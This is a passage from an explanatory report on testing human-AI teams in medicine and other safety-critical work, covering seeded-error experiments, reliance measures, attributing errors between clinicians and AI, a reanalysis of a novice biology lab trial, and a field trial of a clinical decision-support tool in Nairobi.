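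Morey and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for evaluating AI in safety-critical settings. Evaluators should measure the performance of people and AI together, and they should use a range of challenging cases on which the AI's performance is strong, mediocre and poor. A study can easily meet the first requirement but not the second, as many trials of medical AI probably do. The requirements don't specify how large a loss in performance is acceptable.

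Rayo says the team has high confidence in its findings because the study had 462 participants, while most of its earlier tests had only 20 to 30. But the study included only ten patients, and the figures for the most misleading predictions must come from just a few of them. Adding participants makes the estimates for those patients more precise but does little to show how people would perform with other patients. Nearly all the participants were students. The analysis adjusted for clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to show how much practising staff would resist bad advice.

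Outside opinion of Joint Activity Testing is favourable but cautious. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* calls the Ohio State work promising but "not yet definitive". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) takes a similar view of related methods, which deliberately disturb a simulated system and watch how the team copes, and calls for more research to validate them. Joint Activity Testing is also slower and more expensive than automated tests, and its developers are working on software and a simplified guide to make it easier to use.

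### When the AI stops working partway through

Each case in the nurse study stood alone, but on the job people use the same tool for months and might notice if it got worse. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomized experiment on this, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

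The physicians did not follow the AI blindly. Someone who always accepted its answer would have gone from 90% to 0%, while someone who ignored it would have stayed level if the recordings were equally hard throughout. The physicians fell by 23 points, so they were closer to ignoring it. Part of that drop may have had another cause, because in the last block the researchers also deliberately mismatched what the physicians heard and saw.

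More worryingly, few of the physicians realised that anything had changed. Only six (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly, although by then the AI had been wrong every time for a whole block. Many physicians must have rejected wrong answers one at a time without concluding that the tool had failed, so in a hospital they would not have reported it.

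The experiment also tested cognitive forcing, a common remedy in which people form their own view before they see the AI's, and it did not help. In the final block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 48 physicians in all, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm, but it is a reason not to rely on the remedy. The physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and many still gave up a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the AI. Perhaps a first opinion offers little protection when the person isn't sure of it.

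Neely notes that 38% of the participants were still in training, that the experiment covered a single diagnostic skill, and that most real failures are less abrupt. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

### Learning from what happens to patients

The physicians in the heart-sound experiment had to detect the AI's errors from the recordings, but doctors can sometimes also learn that a tool is wrong by watching what happens to their patients. Vinas and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, published in July 2026, with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as having high sensitivity to a drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

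The labels were useless because the drug had the same effect on everyone. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the recovery rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
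| Treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low sensitivity" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from nearly half of the "low sensitivity" patients. As a result, each physician had about five fewer recoveries among 30 patients, compared with the other group. In the second, they rated a useless drug as moderately effective and thought it worked better for the patients with the favourable label.

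Vinas and colleagues conclude that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, because the evidence against the labels was weak. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients in one group and 17 in the other. With numbers that small, the two groups' recovery rates could differ by nearly 30 percentage points by chance. A good statistician who initially trusted the labels might reasonably have kept believing in some difference between the groups.

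In the second experiment, the evidence that the drug was useless was much stronger, and the physicians did judge it wrongly. But their mistake may have little to do with AI. In both experiments, their ratings for "high sensitivity" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. They may have been reporting that percentage without subtracting the percentage who would have recovered without the drug.

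The experiments also did not compare an AI's labels with the same labels from a colleague. Results were similar in an earlier study with members of the public, in which the researchers did not present the labels as coming from an AI, so any official-looking classification might have this effect. In the first experiment, the physicians' attitudes to AI and their opinion of this AI's reliability did not predict how they treated patients, so a hospital could not have used a questionnaire to identify the physicians most likely to be misled.

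The task was also very artificial, as Vinas and colleagues acknowledge. The physicians knew nothing about each patient except the label, and nobody had told them whether the AI had been tested. They may well have assumed it had. But the experiment was easier than real practice in one respect, because every outcome was immediate and certain. A doctor who prescribes a drug may wait months to learn whether it worked, or never find out.

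### Some kinds of error get through more than others

Researchers can study AI errors without planting any by examining the discharge summaries that emergency departments give to families. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a trial from October 2026 that randomly assigned 153 children to either a summary built from standard templates or one drafted by a language model and reviewed by a doctor. The analysis covered 117 of the children, including 58 with AI drafts.

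Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts but caught only 24 of the 44 errors, or 55%. Their success differed greatly between the two kinds of error. They removed 18 of the 22 statements that the model had added without support in the records, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. A doctor who remembers the child may notice an unsupported statement, while a wrong expansion can read naturally.

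Families understood the two kinds of summary about equally well, and reviewers found no serious discrepancies in the doctors' final records. But with only 58 AI-assisted records, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Surgeons also had trouble telling correct AI suggestions from incorrect ones in an experiment with overlays showing where to make an incision. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports that the 19 surgeons accepted 77% of the correct overlays and 61% of the incorrect ones (43 of 71), making the right choice 65% of the time overall. These figures imply that roughly 70% of the overlays were correct. If 95% had been correct and both acceptance rates had stayed the same, the surgeons' overall score would have risen to 75%, even though they would have been no better at catching errors.

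### How test errors differ from real ones

These studies obtained their wrong outputs in quite different ways.

| Study | Source of the wrong outputs | How often the AI was wrong | What people could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morey and colleagues | Predictions for selected past patients | Varied by design | Vital signs and laboratory results |
| Heart sounds, as told by Neely | Reliability lowered on purpose | 10% of the time at first, always at the end | The recordings |
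| Vinas and colleagues | Invented labels | Labels never informative | Patients' recoveries |
| Discharge summaries, as told by Yesil | The model's own mistakes | 44 errors of two kinds | The child's records |

In most experiments the AI is wrong far more often than a commercial product would be, because collecting enough failures at a realistic rate would take too many cases. Test sets contain too many sick patients for the same reason. The high error rate leads participants to expect errors and keeps them in practice at catching them. If AI errors are like the rare cancers in the mammogram study by Evans and colleagues, people will catch a smaller share of them on the job than in a test.

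Seeded errors can also be too easy to spot. Researchers need experts to agree that an output is wrong, and most participants have a good chance of noticing an error that experts agree on. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulation in which the researchers designed unsafe advice on treating sepsis that most clinicians would consider inappropriate, and had an independent panel check it. This was sensible because doctors disagree about the right treatment for many patients with sepsis, but it left out the doubtful advice that clinicians would find hardest to judge. An AI that improves on current practice will also sometimes give good advice that looks wrong, and a test with only obvious errors can't show whether people would reject that advice.

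A test is probably also easier when the AI fails abruptly. If few physicians notice when an AI goes from mostly right to always wrong, even fewer would notice a slow decline. Suppose a tool's reliability falls from 90% to 85%. A doctor who uses it for 20 patients would see three errors on average instead of two, a difference that could easily be chance. A hospital that uses it for 2,000 patients would see 300 instead of 200, far more than chance would explain. The heart-sound researchers therefore favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands of decisions. This only works if someone eventually finds out which of the AI's answers were wrong.

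Participants may also be more careful than usual because they expect the researchers to trick them. Warning them that some advice will be wrong makes them more suspicious, but withholding the warning means deceiving them until the experiment is over. Neely doubts that a claims assessor who approves an AI's work fifty times a day would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That is plausible, but real consequences can also make people more careful, as may have happened with the radiologists Gur and colleagues studied.

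Experimenters can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, and this is the hardest problem to fix. In the discharge trial, wrong abbreviations turned out to be the errors that got through, and nobody had to predict this. If the researchers had instead planted only invented facts, they might have reported that doctors caught about four errors in five. Taking errors from the tool's own records helps, but those records contain only errors that someone spotted. An updated version of the tool may also make different mistakes.

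### The case for seeding errors anyway

Morey, Rayo and Woods, who defend these tests, acknowledge in their AI Frontiers essay that no test before deployment can cover every situation or reveal every weakness. They would use the tests to find out whether people can recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted, and to help them get better at it. They don't want developers to fix each failure a test reveals and then declare the tool safe, since a fix can introduce new weaknesses. If a hospital skips these tests and waits for errors to occur naturally, its patients bear the consequences of the first errors.

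There is also a good argument that unrealistic errors matter less when participants do badly, since people who miss frequent, sudden and fairly obvious errors will probably miss rarer and subtler ones. A poor result is therefore a strong warning, even if the exact figure would be different on the job. This argument applies to the finding that few physicians noticed the heart-sound AI's collapse. It applies less well to the accuracy of 58%, because the mismatched sounds and images may have made the last block harder than real work. It doesn't apply to the imaginary patients, since doctors normally know much more about a patient than a label.

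A good result is less informative. If a hospital plants 20 errors and its staff catch all of them, they could still be missing up to 14% of errors of that kind, because 20 is a small sample. The result is even weaker evidence about other kinds of error. The defenders' reply is weakest here, because it assumes that people are either good or bad at recovering from unexpected failures in general. The doctors who reviewed the discharge summaries caught most of the unsupported statements but missed most of the errors involving abbreviations, so their success with the first kind would have been a poor guide to how they handled the second.

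Seeded errors are more dependable for comparing two designs of the same tool. If nurses using one display miss twice as many seeded errors as nurses using another, the first display is probably worse in practice too, even if both error rates are unrealistic. This is why the nurse study's comparison of predictions with and without annotations is useful.

Neely suggests that organisations plant known errors in their reviewers' work, measure how many they catch, and set thresholds at which the AI must defer to a person. Planting errors in ordinary work keeps them rare and makes them harder to anticipate, but the organisation must reliably remove any that reviewers miss before they cause harm. Yesil recommends comparing the AI's unedited drafts with the final records, which needs no planted errors. An organisation could do both with the same staff, and if they caught 90% of the planted errors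 but only half of the AI's own, the planted errors would be too easy.

### Recovering after the error

Noticing the error may not be enough to prevent harm. The AI Frontiers essay describes a hypothetical nuclear control room that has cut its staff because an AI now sorts the alarms. The AI labels a slow fall in coolant pressure as harmless, and other systems have begun to fail by the time the operators realise what is happening. In another scenario, an AI weather monitor misses a sudden downdraught as an airliner comes in to land, and the crew has twice the work to do in half the time.

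Neither scenario is an experiment, and the nurses' figures don't apply to cockpits or control rooms. But in *AI Guardrails for Human Use*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, a professional body for people who study work with machines, warns that automation and AI leave operators less aware of the situation, so they perform worse when they have to take over. The Society recommends testing people and AI as one system.

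A participant in the nurse study who misjudged a patient went on to the next one, whereas an operator has to deal with the results of the first mistake and may have to work out which earlier readings to distrust. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* recommends measuring how often teams recover from errors, because overall performance figures can hide poor recovery. In a simulator, researchers could let a failure continue and record when the crew notices it, what they do next and how much damage has occurred by then. A test of single judgements would give the same score to two crews that miss the same warning, even if one regains control in two minutes and the other takes twenty.

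## Working out whether the person or the AI caused an error

When a doctor who uses an AI tool makes a wrong diagnosis, the hospital has to find out why before it can fix the problem. An evaluation's final score doesn't show whether the tool's advice led the doctor away from the right answer or the doctor rejected good advice. In the first case the doctor may need to be more sceptical of the tool, but in the second more scepticism would make things worse.

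Suppose a doctor sees 100 cases. For each one, the doctor writes down a first answer, looks at the AI's answer and then gives a final answer.

| First answers | Cases | What the doctor does next | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and AI both right | 58 | Keeps the right answer every time | 0 |
| Only the doctor right | 12 | Wrongly switches in 5 | 5 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | Wrongly stays put in 9 | 9 |
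| Both wrong | 8 | Stays wrong every time | 8 |

Without the AI, the doctor would have made 30 errors. The AI's advice corrected 13 of these and added 5, leaving 22. Over-reliance caused 5 of the 22, and under-reliance caused 9. The other 8 are shared, because neither the doctor nor the AI had the right answer.

If nobody had recorded the doctor's first answers, the hospital would still know that the AI was wrong in 20 cases and that the doctor's final answer was wrong in 13 of them. But it couldn't tell that the AI introduced five of those errors and that the doctor would have made the other eight anyway. If the doctor had at first been right in all 20 cases, the AI would have caused all 13 errors. If the doctor had at first been right in only seven and kept those answers, the AI would have caused none. The hospital's records would be the same in both situations.

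The merged figures could also lead the hospital to the wrong remedy. Seeing 13 errors after wrong advice and 9 after right advice, it might tell its doctors to trust the AI less. If the doctor then switched to the AI's answer half as often, whether the advice was right or wrong, errors from wrongly switching would fall from 5 to 2.5, but errors from wrongly keeping the original answer would rise from 9 to 15.5. Including the 8 shared errors, the total would rise from 22 to 26.

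Many researchers have used measures that don't separate errors caused by the person from errors caused by the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured how well people relied on AI. Ten used the older approach, which counts every wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. Another ten took the person's first answer into account.

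Even with the first answers, whether the AI "caused" an error depends on what the outcome is compared with. The eight shared errors would have happened without the AI, so a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool shouldn't count them against it. But if the AI had been right on those eight, and the doctor had switched as often as in the 22 cases where only the AI was right, the doctor would have avoided about five of the errors, so a developer deciding what to improve should look at them closely.

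### Measuring reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, introduced two measures that use the first answers. Both look only at cases where either the person or the AI was right at first, but not both:

relative AI reliance = correct switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where only the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct decisions to stay put ÷ cases where only the person was right

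In the example, relative AI reliance is 13/22 (59%) and relative self-reliance is 7/12 (58%). The two figures need to be read together, because someone who always accepted the AI's answer would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Someone who tossed a coin at every disagreement would average 50% on both, so the doctor was only a little better than chance at choosing between the AI's answer and their own.

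These measures require many cases. The 95% confidence interval for 7 out of 12 is about 28% to 85%, so the doctor could usually give in to bad advice or seldom do so. To collect 100 cases in which only the doctor was right, the hospital would need more than 800 cases in total.

Simpler measures show only how much people follow the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two of them. The switch fraction is how often people change their answer to match the AI's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calculates it by dividing switches by initial disagreements. If the doctor and the AI gave the same wrong answer in the eight shared cases, they initially disagreed in 34 cases and the doctor switched in 18 of them, so the switch fraction is 53%. The weight of advice measures how far people move a numerical estimate towards the AI's. If a doctor first puts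 a patient's risk at 20%, the AI puts it at 60% and the doctor settles on 50%, the doctor has moved three quarters of the way and the weight is 0.75. The weight is the same whether the move brought the doctor closer to the true risk or further from it.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) instead propose comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and picks the better one. In the example, at least one answer was right in 92 cases, so the ideal score is 92. The doctor scored 78, missing 14 cases that the ideal decision-maker would have got right.

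Guo and colleagues then separate two reasons for such a loss. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The ideal decision-maker would follow the AI in the 22 of 34 disagreements where it was right, while the doctor followed it in 18. An ideal decision-maker who could follow it only 18 times would choose 18 of those 22 cases, miss the other four and score 88. Those four cases are the reliance loss, and the remaining ten lost cases are the discrimination loss.

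To compare studies, they divide each loss by the most that a perfect combination of person and AI could add to the better of the two alone. Here the AI alone scores 80, so that gain is 92 − 80, or 12:

reliance loss = (92 − 88) ÷ 12 = 0.33

discrimination loss = (88 − 78) ÷ 12 = 0.83

The two add up to more than 1 because the doctor with the AI did worse than the AI alone. Most of the loss is discrimination loss, so the doctor needs help recognising which advice is good. Telling the doctor to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would leave most of the problem unsolved.

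The ideal score of 92 is probably too high, because it is achievable only if something in every case shows whether the person or the AI is right. If nothing did, the best policy would be to accept the AI's answer every time and score 80. Guo and colleagues deal with this by calculating an upper estimate, which treats every case as distinct, and a lower one, which groups similar cases together. The gap between the two can be wide when there are few cases, so the discrimination loss is best read as a maximum.

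The distinction has changed the interpretation of at least one experiment, in which online workers answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve their results, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI slightly too often, but that nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

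A more recent experiment shows how a single score for "appropriate reliance" can hide this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised people's acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The overall score improved, but there was no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad, and the paper warns against concluding that they had. When an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more will tend to raise such a score.

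### Why asking for a first answer is a problem

Of the 22 papers in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 reported experiments that asked people for an answer before showing them the AI's. In many workplaces, though, the AI's output is on the screen from the start. Asking for a first answer is also a form of cognitive forcing, so it may change the behaviour researchers are trying to measure.

It is hard to predict whether asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's answer will improve or worsen their decisions. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing, of which this is one form, among the methods that have improved reliance. But in the heart-sound experiment, the physicians who judged first did worse than the others once the AI had failed completely. In a third experiment, which Guo and colleagues also reanalysed, online workers predicted whether defendants would be arrested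 again. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between those who predicted first and those who saw the AI's prediction straight away. That is mildly reassuring, but accuracy could stay the same if one kind of error increased while the other decreased. Results from online workers may also not generalise well to doctors. In 20 of the 22 reviewed papers the participants were novices, so there is little evidence about how professionals react to being asked first.

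For some tasks, it makes little sense to have the person answer before seeing the AI's output. For example, asking a doctor to write a discharge summary before checking the AI's draft would remove the main reason for having the tool.

Researchers can instead give the same cases to a separate group without AI. In the example, this group would make 30 errors on average, compared with 22 for the group with AI. That difference shows a net benefit of eight but doesn't reveal the five errors the AI introduced. To find those, researchers can split the cases by whether the AI was right. On the 20 cases with wrong advice, the group without AI would make eight errors and the group with AI 13, so the AI added five. On the other 80, they would make 22 and nine, so the AI corrected 13. This method doesn't require anyone to give a first answer.

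But these are still averages. The five extra errors could mean that bad advice misled people in five cases and helped in none, or that it misled people in eight cases and, in three others, looked so odd that people thought again and found the right answer. The researchers can't tell which, or whether the AI caused any particular error. The method also requires the AI to give the same advice to everyone who sees a case, which a chatbot doesn't do.

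A study could combine the methods by asking half of the AI group for a first answer before they see the AI's output, and showing the other half the output immediately. If both halves make similar final errors, the first answers are probably a fair guide to what people would have thought without AI. The researchers would need more than 1,100 independent decisions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting that asking first changed the error rate from 22% to 27%.

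### Rereading the transcripts of the laboratory trial

A study's records can help separate the causes of an error even if the study wasn't designed to do so. Hong and colleagues found that novices with AI were no more likely than novices with only the internet to complete a series of biology tasks in a laboratory. Some readers attributed this to a lack of tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. The two explanations lead to very different forecasts, because a better model might give much better advice but can't supply the manual skill to carry it out.

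The paper also suggested that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. But some of its evidence suggested that the models were at fault. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so task difficulty doesn't easily explain the difference.

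Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, examined the records more closely in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026). They reconstructed what participants had done and read their conversations with the models, concentrating on the DNA assembly task. Before any work at the bench, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 and a suitable method for joining them. A good model should have been useful here because these choices need no manual skill.

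In the original coding, almost everyone in the AI group who requested materials had chosen correctly. But many had requested several fragments, and the coding counted an order as correct if it included the right ones. Rodriguez and colleagues used the laboratory notebooks to record which fragments each person had used in their last attempt.

| AI group (77 people) | Original coding | Recount from notebooks |
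|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Chose the right fragments | 56 | 33 |
| Also used the right method | Not separated | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate with a seemingly workable plan | 21% | 41% |

In the original figures, 44 people had the right materials but failed at the bench. In the new figures, only 17 people failed with a plan that could have worked. Another 31 used the wrong fragments or the wrong method, so they would have failed however skilled they were at the bench.

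The recount shows that the plans were wrong, but not that the AI was to blame. A participant could have received bad advice, ignored good advice or asked a question too vague to answer. The transcripts help to distinguish these cases. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice and made several serious mistakes that models from 2026 no longer make. The older models also handled poorly written prompts much worse. If a novice writes a poor prompt that a better model would have understood, both the novice and the model contributed to the error.

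The 41% figure is also uncertain. Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate at the bench "could be as high as" that, because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with a workable plan. If they had succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. But people who chose correctly may have been more careful at the bench too, which would make the true rate lower. Using each person's last attempt could also mislead, since someone might have started with the right fragments, failed through clumsiness and then switched to the wrong ones. The recounted figures cover only one task in one group, so they can't show whether AI users planned better or worse than people with only the internet.

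Manual skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that this barrier is weaker than many people assume. They object to treating tacit knowledge as one thing, and estimate that someone can learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision, or weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. These estimates rest on their laboratory experience, not on an experiment. The trial gives the estimates some support, since more than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult because it takes manual skill.

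The reanalysis does not change the trial's main result. Active Site, which ran the trial, wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gave "some confidence there was not a large effect" on completing all three core tasks. For mid-2025 models, that still seems a fair reading of a small trial. But the reanalysis weakens the idea that hands-on skill was the main obstacle, so there is less reason to expect the same result with later models. A company that cited the trial in 2026 as evidence that its new model couldn't help a novice would be relying on mistakes made by older models that its own model might not make.

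Findings that depend on a model's mistakes seem to go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. By September 2026, 44% of the effects had shrunk to a fifth of their original size or less, and another 34% had weakened significantly. The effects that disappeared were mostly failures of ability, such as inventing references. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how long findings about people last. It suggests that researchers should record whether an error began with the model, because that part of the result may need retesting first.

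Newer models still have trouble with planning, however. In *BenchBench-Cloning*, the best system, GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall on planning complete DNA assembly work. It failed to solve 14 of 50 protocol tasks even with ten attempts at each. Most failures came from missing a check that an experienced biologist would routinely make but a novice would probably miss too. The benchmark's tasks may be harder than the trial's, which Hong and colleagues had simplified. So 2026 models avoid some of the errors that held novices back in 2025, but only another trial could show how many more novices would succeed.

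### Causes outside the person and the model

Dividing errors between the person and the AI can hide other causes. In the 100-case example, the doctor ignored good advice nine times. Stubbornness could explain this, but the advice may also have been on a second screen that the doctor had no time to open. The five wrong switches may have come from a display that showed the AI's answer in large red letters and the laboratory results in small grey ones. Reliance measures record what people did with the advice, but not why. Bean and colleagues likewise attributed much of their chatbot users' trouble to the interaction between person and model.

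Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, sort failures into five groups:

- the machine itself, such as wrong outputs or inputs its designers did not expect
- the workflow, such as too little time to react or too little power to intervene
- the interface between person and machine, such as incomplete or confusing outputs
- the person, such as fatigue or automation bias
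- outside pressure, such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands

They developed these groups from ethics consultations with start-ups and compared them with earlier research. The list is useful for checking that an investigation hasn't overlooked something, but it doesn't show how common each kind of failure is.

Their main example is the March 2018 crash in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. A driver sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, during which the driver had only to watch, with hands hovering near the wheel. The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its programmers had not provided for people crossing outside a marked crossing, and it spent the next 4.1 seconds repeatedly misclassifying her. It predicted a collision with 1.5 seconds left but warned the driver only 0.2 seconds before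 the impact, which is about a person's reaction time. The driver had been looking down for the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

In this crash, the driver might have braked in time if they had been attentive or had received a warning five seconds earlier, and the car might have braked in time if it had recognised a pedestrian. When several changes could each have prevented an accident, their shares of the cause don't have to add up to 100%, so it makes little sense to say that the driver caused 40% of the crash and the software 60%. It is more useful for an investigator to ask which changes would also prevent the next accident, and which is the easiest to make. Telling people to stay alert for hours with nothing to do is easy, but it rarely works for long.

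An experiment can test such causes one at a time by changing the suspected cause and keeping the people, cases and AI model the same.

| Suspected cause | What researchers can change |
|---|---|
| Interface | Show the same advice in a clearer or less prominent way |
| Missing information | Give the AI, or the person, the full record |
| Time pressure | Allow more time for each case |
| Workflow | Deliver the advice earlier, or remove other duties |

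If errors fall sharply when doctors get two minutes per case instead of one, replacing the doctors or the model would be a poor first step. Testing every combination of the four factors is rarely practical, since even two versions of each make 16 conditions, but staff who use the tool can usually suggest which factor to test first. Experiments can easily leave out time pressure by accident, because participants often work through cases one by one with nobody waiting.

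### Cause and responsibility

Finding the cause of an error means working out what would have happened otherwise, which doesn't settle who is responsible. Responsibility also depends on what people knew, what they had the power to do and what others could reasonably expect of them. A doctor who signs the final diagnosis may be formally answerable for all 22 errors in the example, although the AI introduced five of them. The hospital may share responsibility for those five if it kept using the tool despite knowing that it misled people.

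Chiodo and colleagues argue that a system's design affects how easily anyone can assign responsibility. They borrow from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute, and treat the person as something the machine can query. In the simplest arrangement, which they call trivial monitoring, the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. Their example is the Uber driver, who could brake or take the wheel but not otherwise influence the system's decisions. In an endpoint action, the machine does its work and the person then makes one real choice, such as picking one of several routes that a navigation system offers. In an involved interaction, the person and the machine go back and forth, and each answer affects what happens next.

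Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction for safety, partly because each exchange between the person and the AI reveals something about what the AI is doing. This splits one large black box into a chain of smaller ones, but the longer the chain, the harder it is to tell which step led to the harm. Suppose a doctor and a chatbot exchange 20 messages and arrive at a wrong dose. The record shows how they reached it, but the doctor's third message may have shaped the chatbot's fourth reply, which then shaped the doctor's next question. If the doctor had only approved a finished prescription, the signature would identify who was responsible, but nobody could see how the AI had chosen the dose. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explaining a system and assigning responsibility unavoidable.

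They make a good case that the two can conflict, but "unavoidable" seems too strong. Developers can keep the whole conversation and rerun it with one message changed to see how often the wrong dose still appears. This wouldn't show how the doctor would have replied to the changed message, but it could identify the step that mattered most. A single approval also makes responsibility easier to assign, but not more fairly. In the Uber case, as Chiodo and colleagues describe it, legal liability fell on the driver and not the company, despite the late warning and a poor safety culture.

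Chiodo and colleagues worry that human overseers can become scapegoats who protect the company and its machine from blame. European law already places some of the responsibility on companies. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. Chiodo and colleagues think these rules are not specific enough about which arrangements count as human oversight, and would like them to require more than a person who can stop the system.

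British courts have had to decide who was liable when workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos and no one could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held in 2006 that an employer could be liable in proportion to its share of the exposure. A similar approach might work when a doctor, a hospital and a developer have all contributed to a harmful decision and nobody can establish which of them caused it. The comparison is imperfect because a court can estimate asbestos exposure from years of employment, but there is no obvious way to measure how much a chatbot contributed to a conversation.

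Evaluation results can at least show what each party had reason to know. If a hospital's own test showed that doctors reviewing AI drafts missed nearly half of the errors, the hospital can't easily blame one doctor for missing an error later. If the test showed that doctors caught almost all of the errors when they had five minutes per draft, and the hospital then allowed one minute, the time limit deserves more scrutiny than the doctor's attention.

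## Testing in real workplaces

A test outside the workplace usually gives people more time and fewer distractions than they have on the job. At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, one clinician estimates that a team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask, according to the NPR story *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (Michigan Public, 2026). A field trial tests an AI tool under such conditions, where the patients are really ill, mistakes have consequences, and busy staff can ignore the tool.

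Without prepared cases, though, researchers need another way to tell whether the care was good. They can ask experts to judge it from the records, or they can follow what happens to the patients. Researchers tried both at Penda in 2025 with almost the same tool, and the second study supports a much weaker claim than the first.

### Errors that physicians found in the notes

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Clinical officers work without a doctor in the room. The tool, AI Consult, ran in the background of the electronic record. Each time the officer finished part of a note, the language model GPT-4o checked it and returned a green, yellow or red signal. Officers could ignore a yellow signal, but a red one opened a pop-up that they had to acknowledge before continuing.

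Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* covers 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, read the notes from 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, the visits with AI had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

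The published figures imply that the physicians found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without AI and 49% of visits with it. But when Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, only 4.3% of those treated without AI and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had answers for fewer than 40% of patients. Even so, most of the errors can't have made patients feel noticeably worse a week later. Some could still matter, such as an unnecessary antibiotic or a missed case of high blood pressure.

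Rated errors are a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for the harm or benefit of interest. Researchers use surrogates because they occur often and are quick to collect. A surrogate is a good guide only if whatever improves it also improves patients' health, and there is reason to doubt that here. The physicians who rated errors saw only the notes, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the study, the median note had about 600 characters with AI and 490 without. If a clinician asks about chest pain but doesn't write down the answer, a physician reading the note may mark an error even though the patient received proper care. A prompt to record the answer would remove the "error" without changing the patient's care.

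The physicians also agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. When GPT-4.1 graded the notes instead, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 21.5% rather than 13%. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that clinicians had adapted their notes to satisfy one language model, and another then graded them.

Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading surrogate. Of the patients whom physicians judged to have received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% went elsewhere for further care, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Perhaps people who leave with a prescription feel they have been treated. A clinic that counted seeking care elsewhere as a failure would therefore reward inappropriate prescribing.

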